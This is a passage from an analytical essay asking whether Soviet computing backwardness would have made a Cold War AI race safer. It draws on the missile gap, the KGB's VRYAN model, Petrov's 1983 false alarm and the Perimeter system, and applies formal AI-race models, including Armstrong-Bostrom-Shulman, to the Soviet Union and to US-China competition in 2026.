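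In 1961, by Ellsberg's account, new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of turning missiles out like sausages, but he had decided not to build many of the early type. The United States did not slow its missile build-up when it learned this. Belfield thinks the false alarm brought forward the American missile force by about five years, roughly the time before the Soviet Union began its own large build-up. He acknowledges that this is a guess about what Washington would have done otherwise.

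The other case is the German atomic bomb that Szilárd and his colleagues feared. In June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme because it expected one to take three or four years and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Belfield also mentions a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s. The United States expected hundreds of Soviet bombers and built more than 2,500 of its own, but the Soviet Union made only 93 of the main type that worried American analysts.

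Saying that Germany and the Soviet Union were not racing is a little unfair to the Americans who feared they were. German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom. The Soviet Union flew an ICBM fifteen months before the first fully successful American test, and could have built many more than it did. Each country had taken a visible early step towards the weapon, but Americans were wrong about what it had decided to do next.

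| Episode | What Americans feared | What they could see | The rival's real position | American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | A German bomb | German discovery of fission | No crash programme after June 1942 | Up to 0.4% of national output in a year |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Hundreds of Soviet ICBMs | A Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik | Four ICBMs in 1961, by Ellsberg's account | A rapid missile build-up |
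| Soviet cybernetics, 1962–66 | Automated Soviet industry by 1970 | Plans, institutes and conferences | No funds for the network in 1970 | A panel and intelligence reviews, with no known spending |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | A Japanese lead in AI, and Soviet military power | Japanese success in memory chips, and Soviet weapons | Japan behind in AI, the Soviet Union further behind in computing | About $1 billion in ten years |

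These cases suggest that beliefs about a rival depend partly on what the rival can really do. Fear of a rival led to large spending when the rival had done something impressive in the same field or a close one. Japan's AI project was only a plan, but Congress took it seriously because Japan had already won in memory chips. The Soviet Union had no such success in computing. Its best public result in AI, Kaissa's world chess title, was achieved on a British computer. A country that is visibly behind can still frighten a rival, but probably not enough, or for long enough, to start a crash programme. The Soviet lag is therefore still a reason to doubt that an AI arms race would have started, even if Washington's beliefs mattered more than Soviet abilities.

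Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. By American estimates, the Soviet Union would need about a decade after the war to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Officials who remembered this could reasonably spend some money to guard against a surprise in computing, whatever the catalogues showed. Roland and Shiman describe DARPA's whole mission as preventing technological surprise, and Strategic Computing cost about as much as one would expect for such a precaution. In formal models of races, what each side knows about the other also affects how much risk it will take.

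Even the missile gap supports only part of the race claim, that a mistaken fear can make a government build dangerous weapons sooner and in greater numbers. The claim also requires the government to lose control of what it builds, which happened in none of the four cases.

The pressure to give up control did appear in Washington in the 1980s, but in a related programme, missile defence. In March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would try to develop a defence against Soviet missiles, partly with weapons in space. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked Cooper how long anyone would have to decide whether to fire at missiles that had just taken off, and whether there would be time to tell the president. Cooper called the question hypothetical and grew irritated when they repeated it. He privately doubted that the system would work in his lifetime. Computer Professionals for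 Social Responsibility, which opposed both programmes, asked much the same question and warned that such a large computer program would contain undetected errors.

The senators' question came from the speed of Soviet missiles, which the Soviet Union had in large numbers by then, and had little to do with Soviet computers. The ten-year Soviet lag in disk drives did not slow the missiles, so it gave an American president no more time to think.

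## How the side that was behind used computers

In March 1983 Marshal Ogarkov told Leslie Gelb, a former American official, "The Cold War is over, and you have won," according to Gelb's account in RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011). In the longer version that Leese quotes, Ogarkov explained that modern military power depended on technology, and technology depended on computers. He said American children played with computers before they started school, while some offices in his own Defence Ministry had none. He thought the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American weapons "for a generation or two".

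As chief of the General Staff, Ogarkov had no obvious reason to flatter an American. The remedy he discussed with Gelb was economic reform, though he might have wanted to gamble if being behind makes a government reckless. According to Gelii Batenin, a general who served under him, Ogarkov also opposed any planning for a limited nuclear war because he thought it would make nuclear strikes more likely (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). Ogarkov's fear and caution prove little about the whole government. A better test is how much the Soviet Union let computers influence the decision to fight a nuclear war.

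### Scoring the danger of an American attack

In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the United States was "actively preparing for nuclear war". The KGB responded with RYAN, a worldwide search for signs of a surprise attack. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack" and is unrelated to the Ryad mainframes. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes what RYAN's officers had to watch. The 1983 list included the amount of blood in blood banks and the movements of church leaders and bankers. A later catalogue had 292 indicators, including some to be checked in the White House car park.

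RYAN also had a computer model, VRYAN. Most of what is known about it comes from a secret 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The KGB developed the model in the 1970s, after telling the Politburo that it could no longer judge the balance of power without one. The model held more than 40,000 weighted items, according to a passage of the review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. PFIAB never saw the individual items, but it heard that the designers had chosen the factors they thought had decided the Second World War.

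The model scored the Soviet Union's combined economic, military and political power against that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The KGB's experts considered 60 safe and 70 comfortable. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained a decisive lead, so they used Soviet weakness in their model as a sign of American intentions. If Soviet power fell by 2 per cent a year relative to American power, the score would drop from 45 to 40 in about six years, even if nobody in Washington had thought of attacking. The factors that decided the Second World War were also a poor guide to nuclear war, in which a country can deter an attack if enough of its warheads would survive. PFIAB estimated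 that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could still have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would have been enough to destroy every large American city.

This is the most direct link between backwardness and danger in the Soviet record, because every year of economic decline would have looked like a step towards war. The main problem was the assumption that decline meant war was closer, rather than slow Soviet computers. A Cray-1 using the same assumption would have reached the same wrong answer sooner. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, wrote that, judging by past Soviet experience, the planned computer applications might never be put into practice.

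The score's influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month, and PFIAB suspected that a number appealed to Politburo members because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. PFIAB's review includes a prediction, whose source is censored, that the Soviet Union would attack pre-emptively within weeks of the score falling below 40. This prediction deserves little weight, because PFIAB found no military plan tied to the model and no sign that the Politburo had prepared for such a result.

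### The war scare of 1983

RYAN's human reporting was probably more dangerous than its computer. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, called the reporting a vicious circle. Moscow required officers abroad to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them, then was frightened by the reports and asked for more.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. On the 8th or 9th, according to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases, implying that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. There was no such alert. Some Soviet air units went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, recommended that American forces not respond in kind, which PFIAB later called a fortunate decision made in ignorance.

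Soviet witnesses disagree about how close this came to war. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, Ogarkov's deputy at the time, told Hines and colleagues that Gordievsky had invented his story to impress the West, and that "War was not considered imminent." He argued that the General Staff would not have shared its secrets with a KGB officer. If so, Gordievsky could have been right about the panic in the KGB and wrong about the people who controlled the missiles. But Batenin, who worked for Akhromeev, could not remember a tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that worries about war did reach the General Staff and the Politburo that autumn.

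The worst possibility was that a false report would set off a real attack. Batenin said that if Soviet forces had detected NATO preparing to fire nuclear weapons in a European war, they would have wanted to strike first. Akhromeev thought deciding to do so would have taken too long. In August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence complained to Wolf about the problem of "not getting deceived" by RYAN's indicators.

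PFIAB concluded that at least some Soviet leaders had been truly afraid. It is harder to establish how much the computer model contributed to that fear. The only score that PFIAB reported dates from the year after Able Archer, and a 1988 American intelligence estimate said only that the model may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

### Five missiles on a screen

Soviet computers had raised a more immediate alarm that September. Shortly after midnight on the 26th, a computer at the command centre for the early-warning satellites reported that an American missile had taken off. Within minutes it reported four more. Relations were already very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

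The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software. They found no fault, but could see no launch in the satellites' pictures. Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought an American attack would not begin with five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

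Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated" in the many accounts that say Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The computer had already sent its alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, and there is no evidence that anyone there was considering acting on it. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would at most have asked the leaders for a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet missile units physically could not carry out a launch order. The preliminary command made it possible to send one, but the leaders would normally still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Petrov was therefore one of several safeguards, although Podvig had to rely mostly on memoirs and interviews, and frightened leaders might not have followed the procedure.

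The Soviet lag in technology made false alarms more likely but also easier to dismiss. If a warning system raises one false alarm a year and the chance of a real attack in a year is one in fifty, an alarm is fifty times as likely to be false as real, before considering how many missiles it reports. If a better system raises a false alarm only once in fifty years, the odds are even, and an officer who ignores an alarm is as likely as not to be ignoring a real attack. Soviet operators knew their equipment was unreliable and distrusted it. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

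The United States had false alarms too, despite its better computers. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. A Soviet radar commander had caused a similar alarm in January 1978 by running his computer in training mode for a visiting Party official without telling his superiors. The computer reported missiles coming from China. Army headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

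The American officers could check their alarm against both satellites and radars. The Soviet Union could not count on detecting an attack with two kinds of sensor, so it had to design its command system on the assumption that its leaders might not have enough time (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2019). This was partly because it had no radars near American territory. Computers also contributed, because the Soviet armed forces had built three unconnected networks, for air defence, missile defence and watching space. Leese cites a 1972 American estimate that the missile-warning network had "no prospect of becoming effective against a major attack".

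### Perimeter and the "dead hand"

A government with poor warning can launch its missiles at the first alarm, or it can make sure that it will be able to retaliate later. The Soviet Union mostly chose to retaliate later, and Perimeter was part of that choice. It was a backup for sending launch orders if an attack killed the leaders or cut them off. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, describes how it worked:

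1. Leaders who feared an attack gave permission in advance.
2. Duty officers in a deep concrete bunker checked for seismic signs of nuclear explosions and for the loss of all communications.
3. If both had happened, the officers could launch special rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the missiles still in their silos.

Podvig gives much the same account, and there is at least one good witness. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who specialised in nuclear command systems, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). But nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the duty officers had.

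In the better-known story, the launch decision was automated. The Independent reported that Bruce Blair, an American specialist and former missile launch officer, said in the 1990s that Russia had inherited a "Doomsday machine". Rijmenants (2010), a blogger, writes that sensors for light, shock, radiation and air pressure would set off the launch, citing an interview with Vitalii Katayev, a former Central Committee official. Even in this version, people had to unlock the system first.

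Soviet documents suggest that Katayev may have been describing a proposal rather than the system that went on duty. Podvig found that in the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode, which the leadership would switch on in a crisis after warning the United States. The idea did not get enough support, and the system never operated that way. A 2009 post on the political blog Daily Kos says that even the Soviet planners thought it too risky. A blog is weak evidence of their motives, though the documents are good evidence that the automatic mode was never adopted.

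The Soviet government, fearing destruction, considered letting a machine decide whether to fire its nuclear weapons, but it kept people in charge. This is the closest known Cold War case to Cade's dilemma.

Perimeter may even have made a mistaken launch less likely. PFIAB reported that Soviet planners expected only about eight minutes' warning if the American Pershing II missiles, which arrived in West Germany in late 1983, were fired at Moscow. They overestimated the missile's range, which was too short to reach the city. A leader who had to fire within eight minutes or lose the chance would have had to trust the computers. With Perimeter, he could give permission and wait to see whether anything exploded. But a few officers might then decide the fate of millions of people, with no superior to consult. The Soviet government's secrecy about Perimeter, which Yarynich later called "utter stupidity",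 also meant that the system could not deter anyone.

### The weapons the Soviet Union did without

Outside nuclear command, the lag mostly led Soviet designers to build systems that needed less computing. The CIA found in 1985 that they tended to avoid complex weapons with several missions, which depend more on computers. Its analysts had no information that any particular Soviet weapon contained a Soviet microprocessor, though they expected to find one eventually. The analysts could not tell whether designers were cautious by tradition or had learned not to rely on the available computers, and thought both were probably true.

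To cope with unreliable chips, for example, Soviet designers put three computers on each intercontinental missile. If each computer fails on one flight in twenty, and any two are enough to guide the missile, the set fails on only about one flight in 140. The method adds weight and expense but doesn't need better chips. American engineers were by then also putting triple computers in the F-16 fighter's flight controls and the Navstar navigation satellites.

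Designers could not make up for slow computers so easily. The CIA had "reasonable confidence" that the lag had stopped, delayed or weakened military projects that needed very fast computers. It expected the worst effects in missile defence and in command systems that handle large amounts of data as events happen. It inferred this from the state of Soviet computers and did not name a cancelled project. If the CIA was right, the lag kept the Soviet Union from building some of the systems in which people would have had the least time to overrule a machine.

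The lag therefore seems to have made Soviet leaders more afraid and Soviet automation more modest. Its effect on their fear is easy to overstate. Pershing missiles and the memory of the German surprise attack of 1941 would have frightened the Kremlin even if Soviet factories had matched IBM's, and RYAN's worst flaw, that officials asked for alarming reports and then believed them, did not depend on computers. The evidence that automation was more modest is stronger, because it comes from both the weapons and the refusal to make Perimeter automatic.

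However, some of that modesty came from a lack of good machines and might not have lasted with better ones. The CIA expected competition with the West to force the Soviet Union to put more advanced computers into its weapons. Officers who ignored a computer because it kept breaking down might have obeyed a more reliable one.

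## Whether a wide gap makes a race safer

In the 1980s the Soviet Union was behind and frightened, but it mostly kept people in charge of its machines. This single case doesn't show how wide gaps affect safety in general. The weak version of the argument from Soviet backwardness is that any race would have been slow and one-sided. That is reassuring only if the leader spends its extra time on precautions and the follower doesn't drop its own to catch up. Several researchers have modeled this trade-off between speed and safety mathematically, and they disagree about how the follower would behave.

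### The gap divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the model that most later ones cite. In it, teams compete to build the first true AI, which the paper assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

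A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the capability gap between them is Δ. The leader has to find a safety level that the follower will not want to undercut:

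1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. A follower that just manages this succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
3. A follower that lets the leader win gets 1 − *e* if the leader's AI works and nothing if it does not, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Undercutting therefore pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

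The leader can keep the follower out with any safety level up to Δ/*e*, the gap divided by enmity. It picks the highest such level because it wants its own AI to work. Once the gap is at least as large as enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose. The follower could win with a level just under 0.4, and it would much prefer an almost 40 per cent chance of success to losing, which it rates as badly as disaster. The leader therefore has to lower its level to 0.2, where the follower could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions and making disaster certain. The race then has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster. A gap of 0.5 reduces that chance to 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 reduces it to zero. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent with a gap of 0.2 and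 zero with a gap of 0.5.

This makes the reply from backwardness exact. The strong version holds if the Soviet gap was at least as large as the enmity between the superpowers. If the gap was smaller, the weak version holds, and each increase in the gap makes the race safer by a predictable amount. The model measures capability and safety on the same scale, so a gap of 1 is a lead that a follower could only just cancel by skipping every precaution while the leader took them all. The Soviet lag should therefore be compared with the time a government could save by being reckless.

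A leader decades ahead could still have a disaster if it did not know how to make its machine safe. The argument that a wide gap makes a race safer depends largely on the assumption that any leader willing to accept the delay can make its machine fully safe.

### When the leader does not know its lead

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is usually safer when the teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1.

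| Maximum capability | Chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Full information is dangerous on average, across every possible gap, because teams sometimes discover that they are nearly level, and each then has a strong reason to cut safety a little further. But the Cold War gap was wide. Suppose that enmity is 1, the maximum capability is 2, the leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 0.3. If both know this, the leader can take every precaution. If the leader knows only its own capability, the formula gives it a safety level of 0.75, so it runs a 25 per cent risk of disaster to stay ahead of a rival that could not have caught it. With the same enmity and maximum, knowing the rival's capability makes the leader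 safer if it is more than twice as capable as the follower, and less safe otherwise.

Good intelligence about a backward rival is therefore valuable, because a leader that underestimates its lead can waste all of it. A leader that estimated its lead at 0.2 when it was really 1 would needlessly accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The missile gap was an error of this kind, though a similar error about Soviet computers was less likely.

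### Followers that gamble

In the Armstrong model, the side with the higher score always wins, so a follower that is far enough behind has nothing to gain from recklessness. But real projects involve luck, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft on races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) allow the follower to take a chance on succeeding before the leader is ready.

In their model, each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in any period. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a high risk of disaster, because it has had little time to understand that version. A version one level below its knowledge is safer. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe and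 always works. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which again represents enmity and is always less than 1.

A simplified case shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose unless it acts now, and using its crude technology has a 20 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 70 per cent chance of achieving nothing. If disaster counts as a harm of 1 and defeat as a harm of *e*, the follower's enmity, then the expected harm is *e* from waiting and 0.1 + 0.7*e* from trying. Trying is better whenever enmity is above one third. If the technology is so poor that the chance of winning is only 2 per cent, with the same risk of disaster, enmity has to be above 0.83, and most followers would give up.

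A closer race can be safer because a follower that catches up no longer faces certain defeat and will understand the crude version better. It might then be able to use that version with a 1 per cent risk of disaster instead of 10 per cent. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. Those who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly and those far behind accept defeat, but those a little way back may think that a short cut is their only hope.

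They prove that the outcome can depend on a single product, enmity multiplied by the chance that the follower's crude technology ends the race, whatever the result. If the product is high, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. If it is in a middle range, the follower holds back until it catches up, so a tie is more dangerous. If it is very low, neither state takes any risk. The proof requires the well-understood version of the technology to be nearly safe, the cutting-edge version to be moderately risky, and knowledge to grow either slowly or quickly. Their numerical results suggest that the pattern holds more generally.

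A follower that gambles can also make the leader reckless. If the leader expects its rival to cause a disaster, it has a reason to finish the race quickly, even with a machine it doesn't fully understand. The Armstrong model leaves out this motive because its leader fears only defeat.

There is a little experimental evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often.

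The title overstates what the data show. The planned tests found nothing, and the researchers looked at race position only afterwards. Its effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Whether the opponent had just made an unsafe move was a much better predictor, which suggests that imitation may matter more than despair. A volunteer half a step behind in a game also faces a very different situation from a general staff.

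### A leader with nobody behind it

Newer models, most of them about AI companies, cast doubt on the other half of the argument, that a leader with a big lead will be careful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the risk of disaster depends only on how far the most advanced firm has gone, so a close rival can add to the danger only by pushing the leader to go further. Even a monopolist carries on until the extra risk outweighs the extra profit, and in every equilibrium the leader goes at least that far. If the rival is too far behind to compete, the danger might therefore fall to the level a monopolist would accept, which could still be high.

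In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster is possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is high enough, the leader may pause while its rival catches up, after which both advance no faster than safety research. If the danger is low, both race. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

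One of their examples shows how hard it can be to give up part of a lead for safety. The leader has a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10 and will race whatever happens. Slowing to the safe pace until the follower draws level is worth 0.3396 to the leader, against 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but the leader still races. In the Armstrong model a lead is useful only for winning, so the leader trades whatever it doesn't need to win for safety. Here the lead itself earns money, and the leader loses some of that by being careful. An American government that benefited from its military advantage over the Soviet Union might have been similarly reluctant to give up some of it for safety.

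A leading country may also have rival laboratories at home. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race for a commercial prize, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits their research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, so they are assumptions rather than forecasts. The model includes no foreign country, so if it is roughly right, a country's laboratories could race each other even if it were decades ahead of every other country.

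This mattered less in the Cold War, when one Pentagon agency paid for much of American AI research. Haste hurt the Strategic Computing program, but the program rushed because it needed to impress Congress, not because contractors were competing to build a machine first.

### Deterring a race, and what comes after winning

A lead might also stop a race from starting. The LessWrong forum post *in defense of the arms races that end arms races* argues that a country that could clearly win may never have to race, because its rivals will see no point in competing. Such a country could develop a few advanced systems to prove what it can do, without mass-producing them. The post suggests that if the United States had kept building up its forces after 1945, it might have prevented the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power, though the post's writer later conceded that this example is debatable.

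This kind of deterrence works only if the advantage looks permanent. Otherwise, demonstrating it may make the rival try harder, as Sputnik did with the Americans. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this is the more likely result, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

The Soviet record has signs of both effects. In 1967 the government responded to the lag by ordering far more computers, though it never paid for most of them, and by 1983 Ogarkov thought the contest was lost. But the American lead in computers did not deter the Soviet Union from building missiles, which it could do well, so a country deterred from competing in one technology may only shift to competing in another.

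In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks those who favour racing what the United States would do with its lead if it built human-level AI a year or two before China. Its success would prove that such AI is possible, and China could begin to copy or steal it. The United States could sabotage the Chinese programmes, bomb them, share the technology, or simply enjoy rapid economic growth until China built its own. Branwen doubts that any government would carry out the drastic options, and points out that after the Manhattan Project gave the United States a bomb, every other power had a reason to want one.

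A serious weakness of the Armstrong model is that it ends when the first AI appears. A Soviet Union seven years behind might have built its own AI seven years after the American one, in a hurry and with good reason to believe it was losing. A wide gap would then have delayed the Soviet danger without removing it.

Branwen's question has less force if the first machine gives its owner complete control over everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this a key issue and notes that worry about it could lead otherwise responsible governments to cut corners. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, is sceptical that AI would give the United States such control over China, since even a much stronger country can fail to impose its will, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The Soviet Union would have been harder to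 control than any of these countries because it could have retaliated with nuclear weapons even after a surprise attack, and it is hard to see how an American lead in AI would have quickly changed that.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower gives up one dangerous technology. It finds that when the prize for coming first is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Washington's policy towards Soviet computing was closer to the reverse. It withheld the technology, and when it made exceptions, it asked mainly for promises about how buyers would use the machines.

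### Putting Soviet numbers into the models

The gap is the easiest quantity to estimate, because delivery dates give a lag for each kind of equipment. Using these lags in the Armstrong model also requires an estimate of how much time a government could save by skipping every precaution. The table shows each lag divided by each of three guesses at that time. It sets enmity at its maximum of 1 and assumes that capability increases in proportion to the time saved.

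| Soviet lag | Chance of disaster if skipping all precautions saves six months | If it saves two years | If it saves ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (fastest machines, late 1960s) | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 7 years (mainframes, 1970s and early 1980s) | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 10 years (high-performance disks, early 1980s) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If precautions took a couple of years, every Soviet lag in the table was long enough for the United States to complete them and stay ahead. The reply fails only if making machine intelligence safe takes much longer than building it. Nobody can say how long the safety work would have taken in 1975, because nobody knew how to build machine intelligence.

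Enmity is nearly as hard to measure. Leaders on both sides feared domination by the other, but each tolerated the other's gains for forty years rather than start a nuclear war. That suggests an enmity below 1, perhaps well below. Halving enmity would halve the gap needed for full safety, so the table probably overstates the danger of the race.

According to both the CIA's estimates and secret Soviet reviews, the Soviet Union was behind and falling further back, so the case in which both teams know where they stand is a fair approximation. That favours the reply, since the gap was wide.

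The Stafford model depends on two unknown figures, the chance that a crude Soviet machine would have worked and the chance that it would have caused a disaster. If the machine had to be intelligent, it had almost no chance of working. A country that far short of the necessary computing power gives up the race, and the small Soviet AI programme of the 1980s does not look like a desperate gamble. Such a gamble was more likely in the late 1960s, because the BESM-6 had brought Soviet computing fairly close to the leading American machine. If an intelligent machine had been possible then, the Soviet Union might have been close enough to take chances with it. By 1985 it was probably too far behind, and on both models the wider gap would have made a race safer.

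These models calculate the effects of haste. They do not cover a government that already has a machine and gradually lets it make more decisions, which was what Cade feared. The Soviet government accepted a computer's score of its own decline in RYAN and refused to make Perimeter automatic, but it was not trying to build something before the Americans did in either case.

### The United States and China in 2026

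The size of the gap matters to anyone applying Cold War lessons to China. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chains, counts 164 leading models released in 2025, of which 79 were Chinese and 68 American. It also reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, drew about 66 per cent of the activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter is only one service, and a count of models does not show which country has the best one. But the Soviet Union never came close to matching American output of computers or winning customers on this scale.

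Washington restricts what its rival can buy, as it did in the Cold War. Stafford and colleagues note that Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China in 2022, while the Chinese government was investing heavily in domestic chipmaking. Chinese developers still released more leading models than American developers did in 2025.

The Soviet precedent therefore gives little support to the idea that the United States has no real rival in AI. Branwen's one-year lead is hypothetical, but it shows how much depends on the size of the gap. In the Armstrong model with an enmity of 1, a one-year lead allows full safety if skipping all precautions saves six months. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent if skipping them saves two years, and 90 per cent if it saves ten. In the Stafford model, China looks much more like a competitor slightly behind the leader than the Soviet Union of 1985 did.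 Whether it would gamble depends on enmity, which is no easier to measure now than it was then. The Chinese government may not even think it is in such a race. In early 2025, Mateusz found that it seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in building a machine that would dominate the world.

The methods of analysis carry over to AI today better than the conclusion does. It still matters which lag one measures, whether each government knows the other's position, and how the lag compares with the time that careless work would save. Information may be harder to get now, because a laboratory can keep a new model to itself for months, whereas a Soviet mainframe was listed in a catalogue for years. In Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, a long enough delay before a rival learns of a development can make mutual restraint impossible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading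 and a following country, distinguishes keeping a lead from keeping enough time to respond if the other side breaks an agreement. If the lead is short, there may be little time to respond as well.

Other differences make the present case more dangerous than the Soviet one. Nobody in 1980 could have built a machine that outperformed scientists in every field. Several companies are now trying to, and the American ones would keep competing even if China dropped out. In Gan's scenario, slowing from 18 months to 69 adds 51 months. A country seven years ahead could accept that delay and still finish first by almost three years, while a one-year lead would cover less than a quarter of it.
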